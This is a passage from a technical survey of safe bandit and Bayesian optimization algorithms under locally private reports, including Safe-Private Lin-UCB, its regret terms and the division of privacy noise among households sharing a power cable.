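A standard result about random samples determines how many of the largest norms the learner may discard. With 89 functions, for example, it can discard the largest and use the second largest. The learner can then be 99.9 per cent confident that this value has at least a 90 per cent probability of being no smaller than the true norm. The algorithm also uses a neural network, but only to raise the estimate further, so the guarantee doesn't depend on it. In simulations and on a real inverted pendulum,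 Tokmak and colleagues report better results than with SafeOpt and a guessed norm.

The guarantee requires the real function's norm to behave like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms, and nothing ensures that it does. The random functions are weighted sums of kernel bumps, and the user chooses the number of bumps and the range of the weights. Tokmak and colleagues give an illustration with 500 bumps and weights between −1 and 1. With few observations, the expected squared norm of such a sum is about 500/3, so the norm is about 13. Weights between −2 and 2 would double it. The user therefore still determines B by guessing, but the guess is about the weights instead of the norm itself. Work on better estimates continues, for example in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

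### Sampling the noise

LoSBO needs bounded noise, and most of the other methods need sub-Gaussian noise. Radar readings and network delays can have heavier tails, and the noise may depend on the action, as when households react less predictably to a large price change than to a small one. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) requires only that the learner can draw samples from the noise distribution, but it still assumes a known RKHS norm.

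In round t, the learner draws m samples of the noise and takes the largest absolute value as its noise bound for that round. For a single function, m has to satisfy

(1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ 6κ/(π²t²).

Here ν is the tolerated probability that the real noise exceeds the bound, and κ is the tolerated probability that an unlucky sample produces a bound that the real noise exceeds with probability greater than ν. With the values from the paper's experiments, ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the learner draws 71 samples in round 1 and 171 in round 200.

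The tolerated values of κ shrink each round and add up to 0.001 over the run, but ν stays at 0.1 in every round. Tokmak and colleagues claim that with probability 1 − ν all actions are safe, and their proof relies on the real noise staying below its bound in all rounds. If each round failed independently with probability 0.1, the chance of 20 rounds without a failure would be 12 per cent.

Typical samples are better than the tolerated minimum. For continuous noise, the real value exceeds the largest of m samples with probability exactly 1/(m + 1), because each of the m + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. Even so, the noise has about a 74 per cent chance of exceeding its bound at least once over 200 rounds.

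The safety claim may still hold. The confidence interval uses only the sum of the squared bounds, which for Gaussian noise is about seven or eight times the sum of the squared errors in the long run, so a single error above its bound rarely matters. The published proof does not include this argument. Dividing ν among the rounds in the same way as κ would also repair the proof, but the learner would then need about 12 million samples in round 200, and for Gaussian noise its bound would rise from about 2.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) states its safety theorem per iteration, so the same question arises for whole runs of that method.

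Tokmak and colleagues compared their method with a standard one under heavy-tailed noise that depended on the action. The standard method tried an unsafe action and theirs did not. But they set the standard method's noise scale R to 0.00001, while the actual standard deviation at an action of 0.5 was about 0.11, so the test shows the danger of a badly wrong R more than the danger of heavy tails. On a simulated robot arm with Gaussian noise, their method completed 200 trials without a violation.

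### Repeated readings of one action

To see whether the scenario method benefits from repeated measurements, suppose it tries one action n times, with k(x, x) = 1 and a fixed noise bound e. The posterior standard deviation is √(η/(n + η)), where η is the assumed noise variance. Their multiplier becomes B + e · n/√(η(n + η)), and the half-width of the interval is the product of the two:

B · √(η/(n + η)) + e · n/(n + η).

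As n grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches e, so repetition removes the learner's uncertainty about the function but leaves the full noise bound. This is because the proof allows every error to have the maximum size and the same sign, and averaging does not reduce such errors.

The table compares this with the computable multiplier above, for B = 1, η = λ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.05. The natural noise has R = 0.04 and a bound of 0.1. The private reports have σ = 19.4 and a bound of 50, which is a typical value for the largest of 71 samples.

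| Readings of one action | Natural noise, scenario method | Natural noise, ordinary interval | Private reports, scenario method | Private reports, ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 50 | 63 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.026 | 50 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 50 | 0.10 |

With natural noise, the scenario interval never becomes narrower than the noise bound. With private reports, it never becomes narrower than ±1, which the learner already knew from B = 1. The formula gives this result whenever the noise bound is at least B. (SafeOpt-type methods intersect each interval with the earlier ones, so an extreme early reading can produce something narrower. That is luck, and more readings make it rarer because the average settles down.)

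### Private reports and the worst single error

Privacy noise is tolerable only when it averages out, and the scenario method does not allow that. The method's need for samples is easy to meet, because the household publishes the exact noise distribution and the coordinator can draw as many samples from it as it likes.

LoSBO cannot use Gaussian privacy noise because no finite E bounds it. E could instead be chosen to bound the noise with high probability, but for 10,000 reports and a total failure probability of 5 per cent, it would be about 96, while the response is never larger than 1.

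Bounded privacy noise does not help either. Suppose the noise always lies between −s and s. If the true response is 1, no report can fall below 1 − s. The privacy inequality then limits the probability of a report below 1 − s to at most δ under any other response. A method that allows for the worst error uses the report plus s as its upper bound on the response. The coordinator already knows that the response is at most 1, so this bound adds information only when the report is below 1 − s. With δ = 10⁻⁵, at most one report in 100,000 is useful.

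Muñoz Medina and colleagues, for example, used bounded Laplace noise for private constraints. For the household's response, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ give a noise bound of s ≈ 44. If the true response is 0.3, about 1.5 reports in a million improve on what the coordinator already knew. Averaging those million reports gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.006.

The coordinator can still keep LoSBO's useful independence from the RKHS norm by treating the average of many reports at one price as a single reading. With Gaussian noise, E = 0.1 and a failure probability of one in 100,000 per average, each average needs about 865,000 reports, or 99 years of hourly prices. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty, and again requires zero-mean noise.

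Heavier tails can even be an advantage here. Ordinary Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε = 4 protects a single response with δ = 0 and has a standard deviation of only 5.7, compared with 19.4 for the classical Gaussian formula, so an average needs about one-twelfth as many reports to reach the same standard error. However, Laplace noise is not sub-Gaussian for any R, so the confidence sets of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues do not cover it. For a fixed number of reports, Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on averages, can be used instead. A learner that chooses its prices as it goes would need a version that allows for adaptive choices.

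### Clipping before the noise

The Gaussian mechanism needs a finite sensitivity Δ. So far this held because the household's response always lay between −1 and 1. If the response's natural fluctuations are unbounded, the meter must clip the response before adding noise, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest endpoint. This clipping is necessary for privacy, whereas clipping the finished report is not, but both can bias the average.

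Suppose the fluctuations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the meter clips responses to the range from −1 to 1. If a household's expected response is positive, the meter clips high responses more often than low ones, so its average reading is too low. A household with an expected response of 0.8 has an average reading of 0.685. If the average readings of ten identical households add up to exactly 4, their true expected load is about 4.3.

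A wider clipping range reduces the bias but requires more noise. Clipping to between −2 and 2 makes the bias negligible when the expected response is 0.4. It also doubles σ, so the coordinator needs four times as many reports.

For an upper safety limit, the direction of the bias matters more than its size. Clipping responses to the range from 0 to 2 requires the same noise as clipping them to the range from −1 to 1, but it cuts off mainly low responses and so overstates the load. When the ten households' total load appears to be 4, the true expected load is about 3.2, so the cable is safe but the coordinator loses 0.8 per round.

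With heavy-tailed fluctuations, the bias shrinks more slowly as the clipping range widens. If the coordinator knows only that the mean square of the response is at most 0.41, clipping at −c and c changes the average by at most 0.41/(4c). Keeping this bias below 0.01 requires c to be about 10. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 199, so the coordinator needs about 105 times as many reports as with c = 1. It must also add 0.01 to every upper bound on a household's response, because averaging does not remove the bias.

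### Limits on the realised cost

*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) limits the realised cost in each round instead of the expected cost. The learner sees a context, such as a patient's test results, and chooses a dose a between 0 and 1. The cost is g(a) times the sum of an expected part c and a fluctuation of scale R, where g is a known increasing function with g(0) = 0. A larger dose therefore increases both the expected cost and the size of the fluctuations around it.

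With the same margin as in the cable example, the cost stays below a limit τ with a probability of at least 1 − p if

g(a) · (c + R√(2 log(1/p))) ≤ τ.

The learner does not know c, so it uses the upper end of a confidence interval for c. It can start with a dose of zero, which is always safe. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove a regret bound of order d√T against the best rule that obeys the same limit. The permitted failure probability p applies to each round, so p = 0.01 would allow about 100 excessive costs in 10,000 rounds.

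In the experiments, the cost exceeded the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds, compared with 13 to 24 per cent for a method that limits only the expected cost. That method's guarantee still held, because when the expected cost is exactly at the limit, symmetric fluctuations push the actual cost above it half the time.

Their algorithm uses R in the condition above to describe how much the real cost varies, and in the confidence interval to describe how noisy the data are. Privacy noise affects only the data, so under privacy these are different quantities.

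Suppose the limit is 1, the expected cost of a full dose is 0.8, R = 0.1, p = 0.01 and g(a) = a. A learner that knows c can give 91 per cent of a full dose. Adding privacy noise of 19.4 to R in both places reduces the permitted dose to 1.7 per cent, however much data the learner collects. If the noise is added only in the confidence interval, the dose starts low and approaches 91 per cent as the estimate improves.

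The algorithm also divides each observed cost by g(a) before fitting the model. This works for real fluctuations in cost because they are proportional to g(a). Privacy noise does not scale with g(a), so at a tenth of the full dose the division would multiply that noise by ten. A private version could avoid this by fitting the undivided cost to the context multiplied by g(a).

Someone must still supply the real R, which is hard to estimate from private data. In principle the learner can measure the variance of the reports and subtract the known σ². For a household with R = 0.5, the variance of the reports is 375.8, of which 375.55 is privacy noise. Estimating the remaining 0.25 to within a standard error of 0.05 takes about 113 million reports. Once privacy noise dominates, an error in R hardly matters for limits on the expected response. But for limits on the realised cost, the margin depends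 on R as much as before, and the learner can no longer check R.

### Constraints known only through estimates

Sometimes the learner cannot observe whether it met a constraint. For example, a new treatment may have to be at least as good as the standard one, but nobody can observe how the standard treatment would have worked for a patient who received the new one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates the missing outcome by conformal prediction, which builds intervals from a model's past errors.

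They first fit a model to part of the data on the standard treatment. On the rest, they record how far each outcome lay above its prediction. Adding roughly the 99th percentile of these errors to the prediction for a new patient gives an upper bound that fails about 1 per cent of the time, if the patient resembles the earlier ones or the learner reweights the data correctly. The new treatment must reach this upper bound, minus a small tolerance.

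Such estimates use up part of the permitted violation rate. If the user allows violations in a share α of rounds and the bound fails with probability q, the rest of the algorithm may only aim for

(α − q)/(1 − q).

With α = 0.05 and q = 0.01, this is about 0.04. If four quantities are estimated and each estimate fails 1 per cent of the time, only about 0.01 remains.

The search uses an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues that widens its intervals after each violation and narrows them when violations are rare. This controls the share of violations over a whole run, although Avery and colleagues state their theorem as a probability for each round. In tests on a chemical reaction simulator and on film ratings, violations stayed below the permitted rate. When the upper bounds were too high, the learner often fell back on the standard treatment.

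With private outcomes, it would almost always do so. The past errors would include the privacy noise, so for σ = 19.4 their 99th percentile would be about 45, far above any real outcome. The signal for adjusting the intervals would also be unreliable. Even when a treatment really exceeds its threshold by 0.3, the private report would fall below the threshold 49 per cent of the time, and the algorithm would count each such report as a violation.

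A device on the patient's side could instead compare the true outcome with the threshold and send only a randomised yes or no. At ε = 0.5, it would send the true answer 62 per cent of the time. Estimating a violation rate of 5 per cent with a standard error of one percentage point would then take about 40,000 answers.

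## 2025: a linear bandit algorithm that is both safe and locally private

Safe-Private Lin-UCB, which Zibaie, Hutchinson, Pedarsani and Alizadeh published in April 2025, keeps every action within a shared safety limit while learning only from locally private reports. It follows the plan of Safe-LUCB but adds a separate noise scale for each agent and a regret bound that uses sharpness to measure how much reward is lost to the wider margins.

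### Many agents, one limit

Like the ten households, each of the M agents has its own unknown parameter θₘ and reports to an untrusted coordinator with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σₘ. The vector of the M expected responses must lie in a known safe region Y in every round. The reward is a known function f of the same vector.

Suppose two households share a cable that can carry a total expected response of at most 0.4, and neither household may cut its use by more than 0.2, so that the heating stays on. The safe responses form a triangle with corners at (0.6, −0.2), (−0.2, 0.6) and (−0.2, −0.2). If the coordinator earns money only on household 1's power, the best safe point is (0.6, −0.2), where household 2 cuts its use by the full 0.2 to make room for household 1.

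Zibaie and colleagues assume the following.

- The natural fluctuations are sub-Gaussian with a known scale R.
- Each θₘ has length at most S and each action has length at most K.
- The responses lie in a bounded range, as the Gaussian mechanism requires.
- The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between two points in the space of responses, and the region Y is closed and bounded. The regret bound is stated for regions with flat sides.
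- The initial safe set has an interior, meaning that it contains a small ball of joint actions and not just a single point or a line.

The regret proof also assumes the coordinator can produce every response in Y left after removing the safety margin. In the side street, this holds if both households have a θₘ of length 0.6 or more and K = 1. It would fail for ten households sharing a limit of 4 if each could reduce its use by up to 0.4, because one corner of that region requires a response of 7.6 from a single household, and no household's response exceeds 1. In that case, the safety guarantee would still hold, but the regret bound would not apply as stated.

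### The algorithm in order

1. *Report privately.* Agent m sends u = y + h in every round, including during exploration.
2. *Explore safely.* For the first T′ rounds the coordinator draws joint actions at random from a ball inside the initial safe set.
3. *Estimate.* It fits each θₘ to that agent's reports by regularised least squares. Vₘ is the matrix that records which directions it has tried on agent m.
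4. *Compute a radius for each agent.* After t rounds this is

   βₘ = √(R² + σₘ²) · √(d log(M(1 + tK²/ν)/δ′)) + S√ν.

5. *Certify joint actions.* A joint action passes if its responses lie in Y for every combination of plausible parameters, one from each agent's confidence set.
6. *Choose optimistically.* Among the joint actions that pass, the coordinator plays the one with the highest reward that any plausible parameters allow. It then collects the new reports and returns to step 3.

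The random draws in step 2 collect data slowly. In the side street with S = 1, signals of length up to 0.2 are safe for both households. A joint action consists of four numbers, two prices for each household, and the largest ball in the initial safe set has a radius of 0.2. Zibaie and colleagues draw from a sphere of half that radius, so the average squared size of the signals in the least-covered direction, λ₋, is 0.01/4 = 0.0025. If the coordinator drew a separate signal of length 0.2 for each household, λ₋ would be 0.02, and it would need only about an eighth as many rounds. With ten households, it would need about a fortieth as many. The published scheme, however, works for any initial safe set with an interior, including those in which one household's safe signals depend on what the others receive.

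In step 4, stronger privacy for one household widens only that household's confidence set. Over a run of 10 billion rounds, with R = 0.5, ν = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, the set's radius is 4.7 for a household without privacy noise. The radius is 143 at the usual ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and 284 at ε = 0.25.

The certification in step 5 spreads the effect to the neighbours. For the shared limit, it amounts to adding the upper ends of all the intervals. Suppose the estimated responses are 0.25 and −0.05, with half-widths of 0.08 and 0.04. The worst-case total is 0.32, so the pair of prices passes. If household 2 chooses stronger privacy and its half-width grows to 0.13, the worst-case total is 0.41 and the pair fails. Household 1 then gets a more cautious price even though its own data has not changed.

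Step 6 is hard to compute because adding the uncertainty to the estimated reward means the coordinator has to maximise a convex function. In their experiments, Zibaie and colleagues simplify the uncertainty term, then solve one ordinary convex problem for each case and keep the best answer. They put the number of cases at 2dM, but their formula lets each agent's case vary independently, which gives (2d)ᴹ. For two households with two prices each, that is 16 cases instead of 8. For ten households, it is about a million per round instead of 40. The simplification doesn't affect the safety test, but it makes the coordinator less optimistic than the regret proof assumes.

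### Why every action is safe

During exploration every action comes from the initial safe set, so the guarantee needs no data.

The proof next requires the true parameters to lie in their confidence sets. The bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applies to each agent with the combined noise scale √(R² + σₘ²). For each agent, the probability that this bound fails in at least one round is at most δ′/M, so the probability that it fails for at least one of the M agents is at most δ′.

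If it does not fail, the true parameters are among the combinations that the safety test checks. A joint action that passes for every combination also passes for the true one, so its expected responses lie in Y.

The argument does not use the length of the exploration phase, the reward function or the shape of Y, and it holds at every privacy level. In these theorems the coordinator gives up reward, not safety, for privacy, although the paper's title describes a tradeoff between safety and privacy.

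However, the coordinator must know each σₘ. If a household announces ε = 0.5 but uses ε = 0.25, its reports have twice the stated noise. Its confidence set is then about half as wide as it should be, and the safety guarantee no longer holds for anyone on the cable.

### Three sources of regret

With probability at least 1 − 2δ′, the regret over T rounds is at most the sum of three terms:

- exploration: 2LKS√M · T′,
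- the shrunken safe set: Lβ(T − T′) · Sharp(l′),
- estimation: L · max(H, 2) · √(2d log(1 + TK²/(dν)) · (T − T′) · Σβₘ²).

Here β is the largest of the agents' radii at the end of the run, and l′ = 2√2K/√(2ν + λ₋T′). Sharp is the sharpness of the safe region and H is its maximum shrinkage, both taken after dividing each agent's response by its βₘ. This rescaling gives all agents the same margin l′, so one number describes how much the region shrinks.

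The exploration term is for the worst case, where the random action in each of the T′ rounds earns less than the best action by the largest amount that the bounds on θ and x allow.

The shrunken safe set accounts for the reward lost to caution. After exploration, every plausible parameter predicts a response for household m within βₘl′ of the true response, so any joint action whose true responses stay at least this far inside the boundary of Y passes the safety test. The coordinator can do at least as well as the best point in the shrunken region, and optimism can only raise the reward it expects. If the margin is 0.05 for both households, the corner at (0.6, −0.2) moves to (0.45, −0.15), a distance of 0.158, or √10 times the margin, and the coordinator loses 0.15 in reward per round.

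For M agents with equal radii and a symmetric region of this kind (a simplex, which is a triangle for two agents), Zibaie and colleagues prove that the corner moves by √(4M² − 3M) times the margin. This factor is 3.2 for two agents and 19.2 for ten. The bound assumes the worst corner even where the reward does not depend on it. If the coordinator earned money on the total load of both households, a margin of 0.05 would reduce its earnings by 0.10 per round, while the bound allows for a reduction of 0.22.

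The estimation term covers the difference between the reward the coordinator predicts and the reward it gets. As with OFUL and ROFUL, these differences add up to only about √T, because playing an uncertain action improves the estimate.

### The rate for a simplex

Zibaie and colleagues balance exploration against later losses, as Safe-LUCB does, by setting

T′ = (2/λ₋) · (βT)^(2/3)

once the run is long enough. The exploration term then grows like (βT)^(2/3). The margin l′ shrinks like 1/(βT)^(1/3), and multiplying it by βT gives (βT)^(2/3) for the second term as well. Since β grows like √(log T), the regret is of order T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3). Some machine-written summaries of the paper wrongly give √T, which is roughly the rate of the estimation term alone.

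| Term | Growth with T | Effect of halving every ε |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) | about 1.6 times as large |
| Shrunken safe set | T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) | about 1.6 times as large |
| Estimation | √T · log T | about twice as large |

The last column assumes that privacy noise dominates the natural noise. Halving ε then doubles β, and 2^(2/3) is about 1.6. Privacy does not change the exponent 2/3, which comes from the method of keeping safe. Safe-LUCB has the same exponent without privacy when the safety gap is zero or unknown, and *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) reports it for a related method by Chaudhary and Kalathil, in which the cost function changes over time.

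For M agents with the same noise scale σ, the leading constant is

2LK · (d(R² + σ²))^(1/3) · (2S√M/λ₋ + √(4M² − 3M)).

In the side street, the first part of the last bracket is 1,131 and the second is 3.2, so nearly all of the bound comes from exploration and the shape of the safe region hardly matters. This is because the published choice of T′ is far too long when λ₋ is small. For very long runs, choosing T′ to minimise the sum of the two terms makes the exploration phase 80 times shorter and the bound about 27 times smaller, with two thirds of the smaller bound coming from the shrunken region. With the published choice and ε = 0.5, the coordinator would still be exploring after 10 trillion rounds. The regret has the same order in T and ε under either choice.

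### The shortest exploration phase

The proof also sets a minimum for T′, because the shrunken region must contain at least one point. The margin l′ is small enough once

T′ ≥ 8K²/(λ₋H²) − 2ν/λ₋.

In the triangle, a margin of 0.2 leaves only the point (0, 0), so H is 0.2/β after rescaling. The minimum therefore grows with β², or roughly with 1/ε² when privacy noise dominates. For a run of 10 billion rounds, the minimum is as follows.

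| Reports | Largest radius β | Minimum exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 4.7 | 1.7 million rounds |
| ε = 0.5 | 143 | 1.6 billion rounds |
| ε = 0.25 | 284 | 6.5 billion rounds |

At one round per hour, the number of rounds in the second row would take about 186,000 years. Drawing the two households' signals separately would cut the number of rounds in all three rows to an eighth, and calibrating the noise by Balle and Wang's exact condition would roughly halve the number in the private rows.

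A coordinator that stops exploring earlier is still safe, but it may be able to certify little beyond what was known at the start, and the regret bound no longer applies. In the side street, it can always send a signal of zero, which produces an expected response of zero whatever the parameters are.

A separate minimum number of rounds ensures that the random signals cover every direction. For a single agent, Zibaie and colleagues give (8K²/λ₋) · log(d/δ′), or about 12,000 rounds here. Covering all M agents at once requires replacing d with dM, which raises the minimum to about 14,000 and makes no practical difference.

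### Whether safety and privacy must cost this much

Zibaie and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret but no matching lower bound. The upper bound is larger at smaller ε, so the guarantee is weaker there, but this does not show that every algorithm's regret must increase that much.

The exponent 2/3 is avoidable for some problems in this family. ROFUL, which first picks a direction and then shortens the action until it is certainly safe, works with any sub-Gaussian noise. It can therefore run on private reports, with R replaced by √(R² + σ²), when there is one household, one upper limit and actions that can be scaled down to zero. Every action is then safe with high probability, the reports are locally private, and the regret grows like √T/ε. This follows from combining two published results, but nobody seems to have written it up as a private algorithm. Its constants are large, and it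 is not known whether the approach extends to any number of agents, arbitrary regions with flat sides and any reward function that satisfies the assumptions.

The lower bounds known so far treat privacy and safety separately. Zhou and Tan (2020), in *Local Differential Privacy for Bayesian Optimization*, proved one for every locally private learner of a smooth response curve, without a safety limit. Pacchiano and colleagues proved one for learners with a safety limit but no privacy. A joint lower bound would need two groups of households whose private reports look almost alike, but whose best safe prices differ so much that a learner must tell the groups apart to be both safe and profitable.

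### Later work

As of October 2026, no later bandit algorithm appears to combine a safety limit in every round with joint or shuffled privacy, or with Gaussian processes. Several papers cover related problems.

Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, come closest in structure. Their N agents must each earn at least 1 − α times a baseline's expected reward in every round, and they share information only with their network neighbours. The network maximises reward for the average of the agents' parameters, so each agent's data help all the others, and collaboration improves the regret by a factor of 1/√N. The safety constraint adds only a lower-order term to the regret. The algorithm does not protect the agents' data. Averaging over N agents would also reduce local privacy noise, but the households lack this advantage because household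 1's report contains no information about household 2's θ.

*DP-NCB* (2025) combines privacy with fairness. Its local version adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every reward and tries all arms uniformly until the noisy averages clearly exceed the privacy error. Every arm is allowed in this setting, so the long uniform phase does no harm. *The Pareto-optimal Trade-off between Regret and Statistical Inference in Linear Stochastic Bandits* has safety constraints, but combines them with learning why a treatment works rather than with privacy.

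For smooth response curves, separate papers address safety and privacy. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) uses noisy readings of the constraint to certify that actions are safe, but does not include privacy. Dubey (2021), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Private Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, gives algorithms for joint and local privacy without a safety constraint.

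Combining these halves would take more than changing a noise scale. Dubey replaces the kernel with an approximation that has a finite number of features, so a safety test would have to add the approximation error to every upper bound. Zhou and Tan use Laplace noise, which the usual Gaussian process intervals are not designed for. One of their algorithms handles the heavier tails by splitting the data into groups and taking the median of the group averages. SafeOpt with Gaussian noise and Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier would avoid both difficulties, but it would still need a bound on the RKHS norm.

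### What a trusted coordinator might save

The rest is inference from known results about private sums, and no published theorem covers it. Suppose the two households trust the coordinator with their true responses and want protection from everyone else.

Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of any private estimate of a single coefficient. If the feature is present in every round and δ is small enough, the mean squared error is at least of order 1/(ε²T²) with a trusted learner and 1/(ε²T) with local noise. For a million reports and ε = 0.5, ignoring constants, the typical error is at least 0.000002 with a trusted learner and 0.002 with local noise. A binary tree matches the bound for a trusted learner up to logarithmic factors.

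A safety test benefits because local noise multiplies the main part of the confidence radius, while the noise in the private sums of *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* only adds a term. If the coordinator protects the responses and not the prices, this term is at most

(length of the noise in Σxy)/√(smallest eigenvalue of Vₘ),

and it shrinks as the coordinator explores.

For the side street and 10 billion rounds, the tree has 35 levels. At ε = 0.5, the noise in each household's running sum stays below a length of about 4,900 in every round, with a failure probability of 0.025 for both households together. With the resulting radius, the shortest exploration phase that meets the condition is about 48 million rounds, compared with 1.6 billion for local noise and 1.7 million without privacy. Halving ε to 0.25 roughly doubles the exploration phase to about 91 million rounds, whereas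 local noise would quadruple it.

The saving would be even larger in the regret over a long run. With an exploration phase of order T^(2/3), the smallest eigenvalue of Vₘ also grows like T^(2/3). The tree's noise then adds an error of order 1/(εT^(2/3)) to each estimate, up to logarithms, and the wider margin adds about T^(1/3)/ε to the total regret. This soon becomes small compared with the coordinator's T^(2/3) regret without any privacy, whereas local privacy multiplies the T^(2/3) term itself.

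The shared limit carries information from one household to the other, because a strong response from household 1 leaves less of the limit for household 2. The safety test would not leak the responses, though, because it would use only sums that already contain the tree's noise. A full proof would still require choosing the noise to give a stated level of protection when the same two households report in every round.

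## 2025: dividing privacy among agents, and what protection lasts over many rounds

In Safe-Private Lin-UCB, a household that adds more noise to its reports widens the safety margin for everyone on the cable. The same amount of noise does more harm from some households than from others, so Zibaie and colleagues also ask how to divide privacy among them. They set a regret budget and prove that, under one division, no household can gain privacy without exceeding that budget.

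### From a regret budget to noise levels

The result covers M households whose safe responses form a simplex:

y₁/c₁ + … + y_M/c_M ≤ 1/2, with every yₘ ≥ −1/(2q),

where q = 1/c₁ + … + 1/c_M. The number cₘ is the width of household m's range of safe responses. In their example c = (1, 1/4, 1/2), so the shared limit is y₁ + 4y₂ + 2y₃ ≤ 1/2. Household 2 might live at the far end of a weak line, where a unit of power strains the network four times as much as it does at household 1.

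Let τₘ = √(R² + σₘ²) be the total noise in household m's reports and τ the largest of these values. For long runs, the regret bound is T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) times the constant

r = 2LK · (dτ²)^(1/3) · (2S√M/λ₋ + s).

The budget U is a cap on r. The sharpness factor s depends on how the noise is divided:

s = √((M − 1) + (2F − 1)²), with F = max(cₘ/τₘ) · Σ τₘ/cₘ.

F is at least M, and equals M only if every household's total noise is proportional to its c. The proposed division therefore makes noise proportional to c and raises all noise levels together until r equals U. Since r grows like τ^(2/3), doubling the budget allows about 2.8 times as much noise.

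The proof that nobody can gain from here has two cases. If some households add noise and the proportions stay the same, τ must rise. If the proportions change, s rises and τ cannot fall. In both cases, r exceeds U.

Without natural noise, the privacy noise is proportional to c. In the example, household 2 gets a quarter of household 1's noise and household 3 gets half. Natural noise hardly changes this when privacy is strong. With σ = 19.4 for household 1, household 2 gets about 4.8 whether natural noise is absent or R = 0.5. When privacy is weak, the formula can fail. If household 1's total noise is below 2, household 2's total would have to be below 0.5, which is less than its natural noise alone, so the formula requires the square root of a negative number.

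### What the sharpness factor exaggerates

The next table fixes the largest noise level at 1. It covers equal noise and all six ways of assigning the levels 1, 1/2 and 1/4 to the three households. The last column, calculated separately, shows how far the safe region's sharpest corner actually moves. At this corner, household 1's response is largest. Both columns are in multiples of the noisiest household's margin.

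| Noise of households 1, 2 and 3 | Sharpness factor s | Actual shift of the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/4, 1/2 (proposed) | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| 1/2, 1, 1/4 | 19.1 | 9.6 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 33.0 | 8.3 |
| 1/4, 1, 1/2 (reversed) | 41.0 | 10.3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

The columns differ because the proof divides each household's response by its own confidence radius, measures the shift, and then converts it back using the largest radius. In the reversed order, almost all of the shift is in household 1's response, and household 1's radius is only a quarter of the largest, so the factor of 41 is about four times too large. The proposed order is still the best of the six, but it is better than the worst by a factor of about two instead of eight.

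Because the bound is loose, it can improve when a household adds noise. If household 1 in the reversed order quadruples its noise from 1/4 to 1, the sharpness factor falls from 41 to 11.1 and the regret bound improves, even though the corner actually moves slightly further. Noisier reports should not lower real regret, since the coordinator could always add noise to the reports itself. If the bound used the actual distances and the coordinator chose the exploration phase to suit them, any extra noise would raise the bound. In any division that uses up the budget, no household could then gain privacy unless another lost some.

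### Whether the division is fair

Zibaie and colleagues conclude that agents in tightly constrained regions may have to accept less privacy. Their theorem does not show that they must, because it identifies one division that wastes none of the budget, and other divisions can do the same.

With the constants of the paper's simulation, the exploration part of the bracket in r, 2S√M/λ₋, is about 3,055, so a change in s from 5.2 to 13.1 hardly matters. Equal noise of 0.996 for all three households, for example, meets the same budget as the proposed division of 1, 1/4 and 1/2, and is also unimprovable by the paper's definition. Household 1 would have 0.4 per cent less noise than under the proposed division, household 2 about four times as much and household 3 twice as much.

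That trade-off looks so good because the published exploration phase is far too long. If the coordinator chose its length to minimise the bound, the shape of the safe region would matter much more, and the equal noise level that gives the same bound would be about 0.40. Household 2 would still gain, but household 1 would lose 60 per cent of its noise and household 3 would lose 20 per cent.

There is still a case for the proportional rule, because it gives all three households the same noise relative to the range of their safe responses. That range is 1 for household 1 and only 1/4 for household 2. If natural fluctuations are negligible, each meter could also use its own range as the sensitivity in the Gaussian mechanism, which would give all three households the same ε. Zibaie and colleagues use a sensitivity of 1 for every household, so with a base ε of 2 they calculate household 2's ε as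 8.

But a household may want to hide an absolute amount. If someone coming home raises consumption by 0.1, household 2's smaller noise hides the increase only a quarter as well. Household 2 got less noise because of its position in the network, regardless of its own preferences.

Other researchers let people choose their level of protection. *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Alaggan, Gambs and Kermarrec, 2015) sets the level by each user's expectations, which can differ even between items of that user's data. *Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* (2015) describes a recommendation system that gives all users basic protection and gives more to those who ask. Both approaches could supply the noise levels for Safe-Private Lin-UCB, which accepts any levels. On a shared cable, though, each household's choice would also affect its neighbours.

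*Fair Decision Making using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019) found that privacy noise can create disparities when officials use the noisy data to allocate funds or voting benefits. It recommends checking who bears the errors as well as their total size. For the households, this would mean comparing the prices each one receives, because a single regret figure for the whole network does not show them.

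### The simulation

Zibaie and colleagues tested the six orderings in the table over 30,000 rounds, with three households and three numbers in each action. They did not test equal noise. The reward was a weighted sum of the responses, with a weight of 0.8 on one household and 0.1 on each of the others, so the best safe response lay in the corner where the household with the largest weight uses as much power as the limit allows. They repeated the test with the largest weight on each household in turn. There was almost no natural noise (R = 0.001).

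The regret curves were normalised and averaged to compare the three positions of the optimum. The proposed ordering had the lowest average regret and the reversed ordering the highest, as the sharpness factors predict.

The results at household 1's corner, the sharpest of the three, are harder to interpret. The paper reports that regret rose with the noise of the household in the favoured role, and the proposed ordering gives household 1 the most noise. Yet it also says the proposed ordering performed better there. The two statements seem consistent only if the second compares the proposed ordering with the other ordering that gives household 1 the most noise.

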